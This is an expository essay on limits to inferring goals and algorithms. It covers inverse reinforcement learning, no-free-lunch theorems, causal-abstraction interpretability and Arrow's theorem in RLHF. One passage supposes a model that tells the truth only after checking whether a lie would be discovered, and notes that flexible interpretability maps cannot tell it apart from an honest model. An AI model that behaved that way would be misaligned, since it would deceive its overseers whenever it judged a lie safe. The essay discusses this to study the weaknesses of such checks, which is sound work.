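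But such a program might exist, perhaps as a compact theory of human psychology, and the true pair could then be the simplest of all. Even a small advantage might be enough, because the standard way to turn simplicity into probability halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit. A hypothesis that is 20 bits shorter than another therefore gets about a million times the weight. The proofs allow differences of up to *c* bits in either direction, so it remains open whether simplicity would pick out the true pair.

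This argument leaves simplicity in physics intact. A physicist could also add two minus signs that cancel, but the physicist uses the whole theory to make predictions, and the predictions stay the same. An AI system meant to help Ann uses only half of the pair. It keeps *R* and discards *p*, so that it can get her what she wants without copying her mistakes. Two pairs that agree on every prediction can therefore lead it to do opposite things.

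Armstrong and Mindermann also tried other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the first degenerate pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, fails because each degenerate pair has one very simple half. Requiring both halves to be equally complex excludes all three pairs, but not a mixture that uses the first pair in some situations and the second in the rest.

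### When people choose nearly optimally

Most IRL methods avoid the problem by assuming a particular planner. They usually assume a noisily rational one, which takes action *a* in situation *s* with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)), where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the long-run value of taking *a* now and continuing in the same noisy way. If cake is worth 1 more than salad to Ann, she chooses cake about 73 per cent of the time. This assumption rules out the explanation that Ann likes salad and chooses badly. It also makes her errors informative, because the rarer they are, the stronger her preference must be.

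A milder ambiguity remains, called potential shaping. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the formula:

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − β E[Φ(*s*′)]

Φ can be any bounded function that assigns a number to each situation. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E[Φ(*s*′)] is the average of Φ over the situations *s*′ that may follow. Changing *r* to *r*′ adds the same amount, Φ(*s*), to *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every action in *s*, so the person's choices don't change. Conversely, if two reward functions lead to the same noisily rational policy in an environment, they differ only by a term of this form.

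Suppose Ann can stay at home or walk to a café, where she can buy coffee or leave without it. Ignore discounting, and let Φ be −10 at the café and 0 everywhere else:

| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the café | −1 | 9 |
| Buy coffee there | 10 | 0 |
| Leave without coffee | 0 | −10 |

Under both reward functions, going out for coffee is worth 9 in total, going out but leaving the café without coffee is worth −1, and staying at home is worth 0, so Ann behaves the same way under both. Now suppose roadworks block the way and anyone who sets out ends up back at home. With the original rewards, setting out is a waste of effort. With the shaped rewards, it still earns 9, so an AI system that had learned them would send Ann towards a café she can't reach.

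Watching Ann while the road is closed would reveal which reward function is hers. More generally, observing people in several environments can narrow down the candidates. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a learned reward function that isn't fully identified is still certain to work in new environments if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent. A transition matrix lists the chances of moving from one situation to another.

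Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one "anchor" action in every situation. If we know that leaving the café without coffee is worth 0, we can rule out the shaped column. Kang describes a classic study of when to replace bus engines. The anchor there is replacing the engine, and its cost is specified in advance. If the assumed value is wrong, the inferred reward still predicts behaviour in the same environment but may fail in another.

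More demonstrations help only with the parts of the reward function that affect behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied reward functions that are weighted sums of known features. They proved that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve the error. But they count errors more heavily in directions where the data are more informative, so a change to the weights that leaves behaviour the same doesn't count as an error.

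Small departures from the assumed planner don't necessarily ruin the result. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers experts who are slightly mistaken about the goal, and finds that the learned reward function transfers about as well as the expert's own mistaken one. Its framework doesn't cover experts who never vary their choices. If Ann always chooses cake over salad, her choices don't show whether she likes it slightly more or enormously more.

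Large departures are more serious. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if the assumed planner is wrong, the method still finds a well-defined reward function, but this may not be the person's own. The data may not reveal the mistake. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss medical records that omit something the doctor saw. A good decision can then look like a bad one, or like evidence of a strange goal. Their method searches for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's choices optimal.

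Other researchers build specific human limitations into the planner. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some irrational choices by imperfect memory, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning what to do. These planners are more realistic than a noisily rational one, but they are still assumptions. Observing a person in more environments doesn't remove the need for such assumptions, because the reversed pair matches the person's behaviour in every environment.

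### Limiting the damage

An AI system may not need to know the exact reward function. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider all the reward functions that fit the feedback and choose the action whose worst result across them is least bad. Most existing methods arbitrarily pick one of these functions and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli also calculate how bad the worst result could be, so a designer can decide whether to collect more feedback first.

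In one example, a simulated person called Alice travels along a three-lane road and values the balls, squares and triangles on it differently. The task is to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the reward functions that fit it give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. Choosing the midpoint, 0.20, limits the error to 0.82, while an arbitrary choice from the range could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The range includes both positive and negative numbers, so the feedback doesn't establish which way of steering Alice prefers.

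When the task is to output a reward function, the safest choice may be one that doesn't fit the feedback. If we know that Ann strongly prefers either cake or salad, but not which, the reward function closest to both possibilities gives her no preference, even though we know she has one.

Lazzati and Metelli's guarantee holds only if the true reward function is in the set. When they learn from demonstrations, for example, they assume the demonstrator falls short of the best policy by no more than a known amount. If we allow every possible planner, the set contains every reward function, and the guarantee is no better than the bound of half the maximum regret.

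### Predicting an AI agent from its behaviour

Underdetermination also arises when people observe AI systems. Even if we know an agent's goal and that it pursues the goal perfectly, we may not know what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much an observer can then predict about the agent's choices in a new environment.

They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how patients respond to each. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40 per cent of patients have naturally. Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the disease that fit all the earlier data. The chances of a good outcome that follow from them are:

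| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier data, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI will choose B if it has learned the first model and A if it has learned the second. Its past behaviour doesn't show which it has learned.

Bellot and colleagues also determined exactly when past behaviour is enough to rule out a choice. In this example, we could be sure that the AI won't choose A only if two probabilities added up to more than 1: the chance that a patient on B has the new blood pressure naturally and does well, and the chance that a patient on A has it naturally and does badly. The sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so we can't rule out A. Patients with other blood pressures don't help, because the data don't show how they would respond at the new level. In this example, the sum can exceed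 1 only if more than half of all patients have the new blood pressure naturally.

Observing the agent in several environments tightens these limits. If the agent knows that something about a variable has changed, but not what, an observer cannot rule out any choice. Bellot and colleagues also considered whether an agent believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group. Behaviour alone can never establish this, though it does put some limits on how much harm the agent thinks it causes.

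These results assume that observers can measure what the agent is trying to maximise. If the agent pursues a different goal with no known connection to the measured one, its past behaviour again rules out nothing.

### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as choosing well, which can't be derived from observation alone. They compare this to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, so the rest has to come from somewhere else.

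A modest assumption can let us infer both what a person wants and how she is biased. If we assume that Ann chooses well when both dishes are in front of her and she isn't in a hurry, her choices under those conditions show that she likes cake. If she often ends up with salad when an online menu selects it by default, we can also measure how strongly defaults influence her. Without the assumption, we could infer nothing about her biases from the same data.

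Inferring what a person wants requires assumptions even if we can observe how she makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who decides to call. She may want to win and have judged from the cards that her opponent's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. We could tell from her decision procedure whether she used the cards or his manner, but only if we knew what each part of the procedure represented, and working that out also requires interpretation.

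The theorem doesn't show that AI can't learn what people want, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't claim that it does. Every inference needs assumptions, and needing them doesn't make learning impossible. Even expecting the sun to rise tomorrow requires assuming that the future will resemble the past. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge each other's preferences and often agree, so people must already share assumptions of the right kind.

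If the future stopped resembling the past, astronomers would notice because their predictions would fail. But an AI system that has confused Ann's goals with her mistakes can still predict everything she does, including her complaints about its help, which it will treat as more mistakes. Its designers can't rely on prediction errors to correct it, so they have to decide in advance which of Ann's reactions count as evidence that it has misunderstood her.

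## When every hypothesis fits: no-free-lunch theorems and unrestricted readings of neural networks

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is easy to prove because it allows every possible planner. Two other results reach broad conclusions in the same way. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that all learning methods are equally good on average across every possible pattern in the data. If every possible way of reading a neural network is allowed, almost any network implements almost any algorithm, according to a theorem from 2025.

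### Counting errors

In supervised learning, a method receives labeled examples and predicts the labels of new cases. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses bowls of oatmeal as an example. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose we have tasted five kinds and want to predict whether the other three are tasty.

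There are eight ways of labelling the three untasted kinds. Whatever we predict, our errors are distributed like this:

| Wrong predictions | Number of labellings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |

That makes 12 errors over eight labellings, an average of 1.5. A quicker proof pairs each labelling with its opposite. Any prediction that is wrong under one is right under the other, so the errors for each pair add up to 3. The same pairing, applied to *R* and −*R*, gave the bound of half the maximum regret.

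This calculation doesn't use the labels of the five bowls we tasted. A method that looks for patterns therefore does no better on average than one that ignores the data, or one that finds the pattern and predicts the opposite. David Wolpert, who proved the first such theorems in the 1990s, illustrates this with cross-validation in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020). Cross-validation is the standard practice of comparing methods on data held back from training and choosing the best. Wolpert imagines a scientist who always chooses the worst instead, and by the theorem, the two procedures have the same average error.

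### What the average assumes

Giving all eight labellings equal weight means assuming that a fair coin flip determines each unseen label. The seen labels then contain no information about the unseen ones, so no method can learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an early critique that called this a universe "in which learning is impossible".

Different weights give a different result. Suppose we know that tastiness depends on at most one of the three features. That leaves eight rules: all bowls are tasty, none are, or one feature decides, in either direction. Any two of these rules disagree about at least four kinds of bowl. Only three kinds are untasted, so any two rules disagree about at least one kind that we have tasted. Exactly one rule therefore fits our data, and it gets all three untasted kinds right, while the rule that fits worst gets all three wrong.

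The no-free-lunch theorem still holds for this method, but the resulting increase in errors is small. The method makes no errors on eight of the 256 ways of labelling all eight kinds of bowl. On the other 248, it averages about 1.55 errors instead of 1.5.

Wolpert describes the uniform distribution as a tool for showing that a method's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it's used on. He doesn't claim that the world is uniformly random. But he argues that knowing real problems aren't uniformly distributed doesn't, by itself, tell us which method suits them. If we average over all possible *distributions* of problems, all methods again perform equally well.

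Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only moves the difficulty from labellings to distributions, because an equal weighting of distributions needs justification just as much. In their view, Wolpert should defend the weights that make all methods equal before he asks users of a method to show that the world favours it. Their objection holds against the claim that all methods are equivalent, because that claim has no support without those weights.

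### No method works everywhere

A weaker theorem, which needs no weights, is that for every method that works from data alone, there is a problem on which it does badly and some other method does well. In the oatmeal example, the three untasted kinds could each have the opposite label to the one the method predicts. The method would then get all three wrong, while a method that always outputs those labels would get them all right.

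The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a version for endless sequences in 1963, using a diagonal argument. For any program that predicts the next item of a sequence of zeros and ones, we can build a sequence in which each item is the opposite of the program's prediction. The program is always wrong about this sequence, but another program can predict it perfectly by running the first and flipping its answers.

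Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this theorem but deny that it undermines ordinary machine learning. They point out that most standard methods take both data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules or a starting distribution over such rules. We can then judge a method relative to the model. With the eight one-feature rules as the model, for example, choosing the rule that best fits the data is provably better than choosing the one that fits worst.

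The choice of model still needs a defence. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that every inference needs some assumption, but that this doesn't mean all inferences share one, such as "nature is uniform". Someone who assumes that a single feature decides whether oatmeal is tasty can defend this with what they know about oatmeal. That knowledge rests on further assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the regress may never end. But people do justify inferences this way in practice, and it is easier than defending a principle about the whole universe.

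Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems share so much structure that one kind of method can handle many of them. They measure this structure by how far a program can compress the data. For random labels, the chance of saving 21 bits or more is at most about one in a million, however long the list. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real data sets, including pictures and tables of numbers, and most of these sets of labels shrank far more than chance could explain.

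They also rearranged tables of data on airline delays, advertising clicks and other subjects into images, and trained computer-vision networks on them. The images had no recognisable visual content, yet the networks still learned from them, and a mathematical bound based on the simplicity of their solutions accounted for most of their accuracy. Similarly, GPT-3 favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones, as did untrained language models to some extent.

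None of this refutes the theorem. Wolpert's usual reply to arguments from simplicity is that they assume a particular distribution of problems, and the argument from Goldblum and colleagues does too. They add evidence that the assumption has been true so far, which is about as much support as anyone can offer for an assumption about the world.

The theorem implies that tests of an AI system in some situations are evidence about its behaviour in others only given an assumption that connects them. Engineers who base a safety claim on tests should therefore state that assumption.

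### Matching a network to an algorithm

Looking inside a system is one way to learn more than tests reveal. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a neural network has learned. A network processes its input in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The hard part is working out what these numbers represent.

Causal abstraction tests such claims by experiment. A common test case is a puzzle about four objects, where the answer is yes if the first two and the last two both match, or if neither pair does. An obvious algorithm computes *L*, whether the first two match, then *R*, whether the last two match, and then whether *L* and *R* are equal. A trained network gives the right answers, and we want to know whether it computes *L* along the way.

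To find out, we need an alignment map. This is an invertible function that turns the activations in a layer into an equally long list of new numbers, some of which we take to represent *L*. Then we perform an interchange intervention:

1. Run the algorithm on a base input, such as two stars followed by a sun and a moon. *L* is yes and *R* is no, so the answer is no.
2. Replace *L* with the value it has for a second input whose first two objects differ. Now *L* and *R* are both no, so the answer becomes yes.
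3. Do the same to the network. Apply the map to its activations for both inputs, copy the numbers for *L* from the second input to the base input, reverse the map, and let the remaining layers run.

The network passes if it now also answers yes. Its interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests that it passes. Guessing would score about 50 per cent on this puzzle, and a score of 100 per cent looks like strong evidence that the network computes *L*. In practice, researchers find the map by training it to score well, and usually restrict it to rotations or similar linear functions.

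### Any network, any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow every invertible map, we can match any network perfectly to any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
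- In every layer, each possible output results from some set of activations.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that, if we ignore rounding, the second holds with probability 1 for a newly initialised transformer, the kind of network behind language models.

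The proof relies on the map being able to do all the computation. Every input produces distinct activations, so a complicated enough map can identify the input from them, like a lookup table. It then computes *L* for that input, writes the result in the place reserved for *L*, and stores the input's identity in the spare place.

Now we intervene by setting *L* to a new value. If the new value is the same as the old one, nothing changes, and the network gives its usual correct answer. If it is different, we get a combination that no real input produces, such as "two stars, but *L* is no". We can choose where the reversed map sends this combination, so we pick activations that make the network output what the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The first assumption leaves room for all these choices, because a list of inputs uses up only a tiny part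 of the space of activations.

The network has contributed almost nothing, just as the reward function contributes nothing when the planner returns the same policy for every reward function.

This would be a serious problem for anyone using the method to check an AI system's motives. Suppose a model has been honest on every input we consider. One algorithm for this behaviour simply reports the truth. Another checks whether a lie would be discovered, finds each time that it would, and then reports the truth. With unrestricted maps, both algorithms could match the model perfectly.

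### Perfect scores on untrained models

Even if a map exists, it might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They used neural networks as flexible non-linear maps and tested them on inputs that were not in the training data.

On the puzzle with two pairs, linear maps scored well in the early layers of a small network and much worse in the third, while non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer. A researcher who tried only linear maps might conclude that the network computes *L* early on and then discards it. Non-linear maps scored over 80 per cent even on a network with random weights.

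Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. At every size, the algorithm could be aligned with 100 per cent accuracy to models with random weights. The two smallest models never learned the task even when fully trained, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them, though less accurately than before training. So the theorem's last assumption, that the network solves the task, mattered little in practice.

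Training did affect how simple the map could be. The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers was almost perfect from the start, whereas maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Linear maps came close only for the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. This suggests that training builds something like the algorithm into the network, and that the simpler maps detect it.

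One algorithm for the puzzle, which copies the first object and computes the answer from there, scored around 50 per cent with every kind of map, even the flexible ones. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists, so the maps tested were probably still too small. The flexible maps' scores also fell sharply when the test sentences contained different names from those used in training, which suggests that the maps had not captured how the model handles names in general.

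### The case for linear maps

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can't act as lookup tables and aren't covered by the theorem. But we may then miss whatever a network stores nonlinearly. For instance, small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can store a symbol in the direction of the activations and its position in their size, and no linear map can separate the two.

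Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers may miss real structure if they allow only linear maps, but they will find structure everywhere if they allow any map, and they have no principled way to choose a limit in between. Sutter and colleagues have an intuition that linear maps gave the truer picture of the Pythia models, but say they cannot justify it formally. Researchers had the same argument about an older technique, in which they train a small "probe" to read information from activations, and never settled how powerful the probe should be.

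How much we lose by allowing only linear maps depends on how often large models store variables non-linearly. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no case where researchers had shown that a pretrained large language model stores one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly, but most researchers had looked only with linear maps.

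Geiger and colleagues, two of whom helped develop causal abstraction, see the theorem as a new version of an old philosophical argument. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued in the late 1980s and early 1990s that almost any object runs almost any program if we may match physical states to computational states however we like. Philosophers replied that the object's parts must also *cause* one another to change in the way the program requires. The 2025 theorem shows that this reply isn't enough, since interchange interventions test for those causal relations.

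They accept the conclusion. We can use even a contrived map to work out how to change the network's activations to get the output the algorithm predicts, and they are willing to call that implementation in a minimal sense. But the map doesn't give us a good explanation, because we almost always want to know what a network will do with new inputs or after more training, not only what it does on a fixed set of inputs. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces because she compares the two pairs, she should also solve it with arrows. A map that has nothing to do with how the network works gives us no reason to expect the network to handle new cases as the algorithm would.

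This seems the right standard, and it provides a better reason than tradition for using linear maps. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict when a model would handle altered questions, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira. The no-free-lunch theorem is also relevant here, because we learn a map from examples, and trusting it on new inputs requires an assumption about how the network treats them.

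### Features the network doesn't use

Restricting the map does not make the explanation unique. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possibility. One of them computed "exactly one of *A* and *B* is true". We can compute this by checking that at least one is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking separately for "*A* without *B*" and "*B* without *A*". Méloux and colleagues matched the variables of two candidate algorithms directly to groups of neurons. Both algorithms passed every interchange test, each in several different places in the network.

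They suggest this may not matter if we only want to predict and control the network. It matters more if we want to know which of two algorithms the network is really using, as with the two explanations of honesty.

A linear map can also find an algorithm that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a deliberately absurd grammar rule, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine ones take "are". In their example, a language model has an extra neuron, *g*, that is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman and isn't connected to anything. Elsewhere in the same layer, a number *s* controls the verb, so that the model writes "is" when *s* is negative and "are" when it is positive. For any singular subject, *s* is, say, −0.5.

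Now let the map replace *g* and *s* with their sum and their difference:

| | *g* | *s* | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man…" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| "The woman…" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "The man…" with the woman's sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Copying the sum from the woman's sentence to the man's makes *s* positive, and the model writes "The man are". The map has created the apparent connection between gender and the verb. The paper proves that such a linear map exists whenever one direction in the activations separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A similar theorem, with stricter conditions, covers rotations.

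The same thing happens in real models. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation made the subject's gender control the verb. That result is implausible on its face, but a second example could easily have misled people. Rotations had failed to find a variable for carrying the one when Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers. The more flexible map found a feature that behaved like one, since switching it off made the model answer 81 instead of 91 when adding 27 and 64. Yet with the two dimensions containing this feature deleted, the model still got 98.8 per cent of its sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. Deleting two random dimensions made no difference either.

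Networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong evidence rather than proof that the model wasn't using the feature. Llama might also have a variable for carrying that it stores non-linearly. To look for one, researchers would need an even more flexible map, which would make it easier to find another feature the model doesn't use.

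## Pivotal voters: Arrow's theorem and combining many people's preferences

An AI system that serves many people would have to combine their conflicting preferences even if we knew exactly what each person wants. Several AI papers treat Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950, as a limit on aligning a system with a whole population.

### The Condorcet cycle

Ann, Ben and Carol want to order one dish to share. They rank the options like this:

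| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Curry | Sushi | Pizza |
| Ben | Pizza | Curry | Sushi |
| Carol | Sushi | Pizza | Curry |

Ben and Carol prefer pizza to curry, Ann and Ben prefer curry to sushi, and Ann and Carol prefer sushi to pizza. Whichever dish they order, two of the three would have preferred the same alternative. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

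We can avoid the cycle by counting points. With three options, the Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. It always produces a ranking, though here all three dishes tie on three points.

The Borda count has a different weakness. Suppose three people rank pizza first, curry second and sushi third, while two people rank curry first, sushi second and pizza third. Curry beats pizza by 7 points to 6. If the two people who ranked curry first then move sushi to last place, pizza beats curry by 8 points to 7. The group's ranking of pizza and curry has reversed, even though nobody changed their mind about which of the two they prefer.

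### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether any rule avoids both problems. A rule takes each voter's ballot, a ranking that may include ties, and returns a ranking for the group. We write *a* ≻ᵢ *b* if voter *i* ranks *a* above *b*, *a* ≻ *b* if the group does, and *a* ≽ *b* if the group ranks *a* at least as high as *b*. A prime (′) marks the rankings for a second set of ballots.

| Requirement | In words | In symbols |
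|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted ballots | The rule works for every combination of ballots | The domain is every list (≽₁, …, ≽ₙ) of rankings |
| Transitivity | The group's ranking has no cycles | If *a* ≽ *b* and *b* ≽ *c*, then *a* ≽ *c* |
| Unanimity | If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group | If *a* ≻ᵢ *b* for every *i*, then *a* ≻ *b* |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two | If ≽ᵢ and ≽′ᵢ agree on *a* and *b* for every *i*, then so do ≽ and ≽′ |
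| No dictator | No voter always gets their way | There is no *i* such that *a* ≻ᵢ *b* implies *a* ≻ *b* for all options and all ballots |

By Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all five requirements when there are at least three options and a finite number of voters. Majority voting on each pair fails transitivity, and the Borda count fails independence. With only two options, majority voting meets all five.

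### The pivotal voter

Arrow's proof was longer than the versions most textbooks now use. Salvador Barberà introduced the pivotal voter in 1980, and *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) simplified the argument further. The proof shows that any rule that meets the other four requirements has a dictator, and it identifies which voter that is.

Suppose every voter ranks some option *b* either first or last, with no ties. The group must then also rank *b* first or last, even if the voters are evenly divided. If it didn't, the group would have *a* ≽ *b* and *b* ≽ *c* for two other options *a* and *c*. Ballots are unrestricted, so we can let every voter move *c* above *a* without moving *b*. Since *b* is at the top or bottom of every ballot, no voter's ranking of *a* and *b*, or of *b* and *c*, has changed. By independence, the group still has *a* ≽ *b* and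 *b* ≽ *c*, so *a* ≽ *c* by transitivity. But every voter now ranks *c* above *a*, so unanimity requires *c* ≻ *a*, which is a contradiction.

Next, let every voter rank *b* last. By unanimity, the group ranks it last. The voters then move *b* from last place to first, one voter at a time. Once all have moved it, the group ranks *b* first, again by unanimity. The group can never rank *b* anywhere in between, so one voter's change must move *b* from last to first in the group's ranking. We call this pivotal voter *k*.

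To see that *k* gets their way on any two other options *a* and *c*, suppose *k* ranks *a* above *c* and let everyone else rank these two however they like. By independence, the position of *b* doesn't affect how the group ranks *a* and *c*, so we can put *b* wherever it is useful:

| | Voters before *k* | Voter *k* | Voters after *k* | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the flip | *b* first | *b* last | *b* last | *b* last |
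| Just after the flip | *b* first | *b* first | *b* last | *b* first |
| Test ballots | *b* first | *a* above *b* above *c* | *b* last | *a* above *b* above *c* |

On the test ballots, every voter ranks *a* and *b* as they did just before the flip, when the group ranked *b* last, so by independence the group still prefers *a* to *b*. Every voter also ranks *b* and *c* as they did just after the flip, when the group ranked *b* first, so the group prefers *b* to *c*. By transitivity, the group prefers *a* to *c*, however the other voters rank *a* and *c*.

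Finally, *k* also dictates pairs that include *b*. Repeating the argument with *c* in place of *b* shows that some voter dictates every pair without *c*, including *a* and *b*. Changing only *k*'s ballot reversed the group's ranking of *a* and *b*, so that voter must be *k*, which makes *k* a dictator.

With three voters and majority voting, the ballots in the Condorcet cycle can serve as the test ballots. If Ann, Ben and Carol move curry to first place one at a time, in that order, Ben is pivotal. Their original ballots are test ballots with pizza as *a*, curry as *b* and sushi as *c*. The majority ranks pizza above curry and curry above sushi, so transitivity would require it to rank pizza above sushi. Only Ben ranks them that way, so majority voting violates transitivity, which is why the proof doesn't make Ben a dictator.

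Restricting the ballots can block the proof. If everyone's preferences follow a single line of options, as with the Forest Service's land-use plans, nobody ranks the middle of three options last. The proof then can't start with that option at the bottom of every ballot. With an odd number of voters, majority voting meets the other four requirements on such ballots.

### Strategic voting

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a related theorem about rules that choose a single winner. If at least three options can win and no voter can ever get a better result by misreporting their preferences, the rule has a dictator. The proof can take the same approach, replacing independence with the condition that misreporting never helps. Suppose *a* wins, and one voter changes their ballot without moving anything above *a*. Then *a* must still win. If *c* won instead,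 the voter would gain by switching to the new ballot if they preferred *c* to *a*, or by switching back if they preferred *a*. We can now raise *b* from last place to first, one ballot at a time, until it wins. The voter whose change makes *b* win is the dictator.

### Learning from many people's comparisons

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and their comparisons are used to fit a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

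Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to this process by treating the people giving feedback as voters on the model's responses. Mishra concludes that any voting rule meeting the theorem's other requirements must give all the power to one voter. Suppose 30 per cent of voters rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, 45 per cent rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 2 wins if the rule is to choose the response with the most first places. If we instead eliminate response 3, which has the fewest first places, and transfer its votes, response 1 beats response 2 by 55 to 45. (Mishra gives the two winners the other way round.) Two companies using different rules could therefore train different models on the same feedback, so Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rule.

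In practice developers usually don't hold a vote. They pool the comparisons and fit one reward model, typically assuming that people are noisily rational, as most inverse reinforcement learning does. Suppose every pair of responses appears equally often and the reward model can give any response any number *r*. The best fit then satisfies, for each response *x*:

Σ σ(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*)

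Both sums run over all the other responses *y*. The share of people who prefer *x* to *y* is *p*(*x*, *y*), and σ is an increasing function that turns a difference in reward into a probability. The left side grows with *r*(*x*), so responses that win more often on average get higher rewards. Ranking responses by average win rate is the same as using the Borda count.

This simplified version of RLHF therefore has no dictator, and it is consistent with Arrow's theorem because it fails independence. When the five people choose only between pizza and curry, pizza wins by three votes to two. If the third option is a slightly worse copy of curry, which everyone ranks just below curry, then curry wins by 7 points to 6. In the same way, adding near-copies of one response to the comparisons can change which response a model learns to prefer, which is a real defect but a much milder one than letting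 one person decide everything.

### Ratings instead of rankings

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems because it depends on two constraints they may not face. One is that we can't compare the strength of different people's preferences. The other is that people need an incentive to be honest, but that requirement comes from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, not Arrow's, which holds even if everyone votes honestly.

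Eckersley is right about comparing strengths. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol rate each dish from 0 to 10:

| | Pizza | Curry | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Ben | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Carol | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 24 | 15 |

Their rankings still form a cycle, but curry has the highest total. Adding up ratings always gives a transitive ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator. It also meets a version of independence, because the group's ranking of two dishes depends only on the ratings of those two dishes.

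This works only if Carol's 10 means the same as Ann's. If we multiply all of Carol's ratings by ten, sushi wins with 105 points to pizza's 70 and curry's 69, although her preferences haven't changed. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds if we can stretch or shift each person's scale separately without changing what the ratings mean. So ratings avoid the theorem only if we also have a reason to treat different people's numbers as comparable. People may also exaggerate once they know how we will use their ratings.

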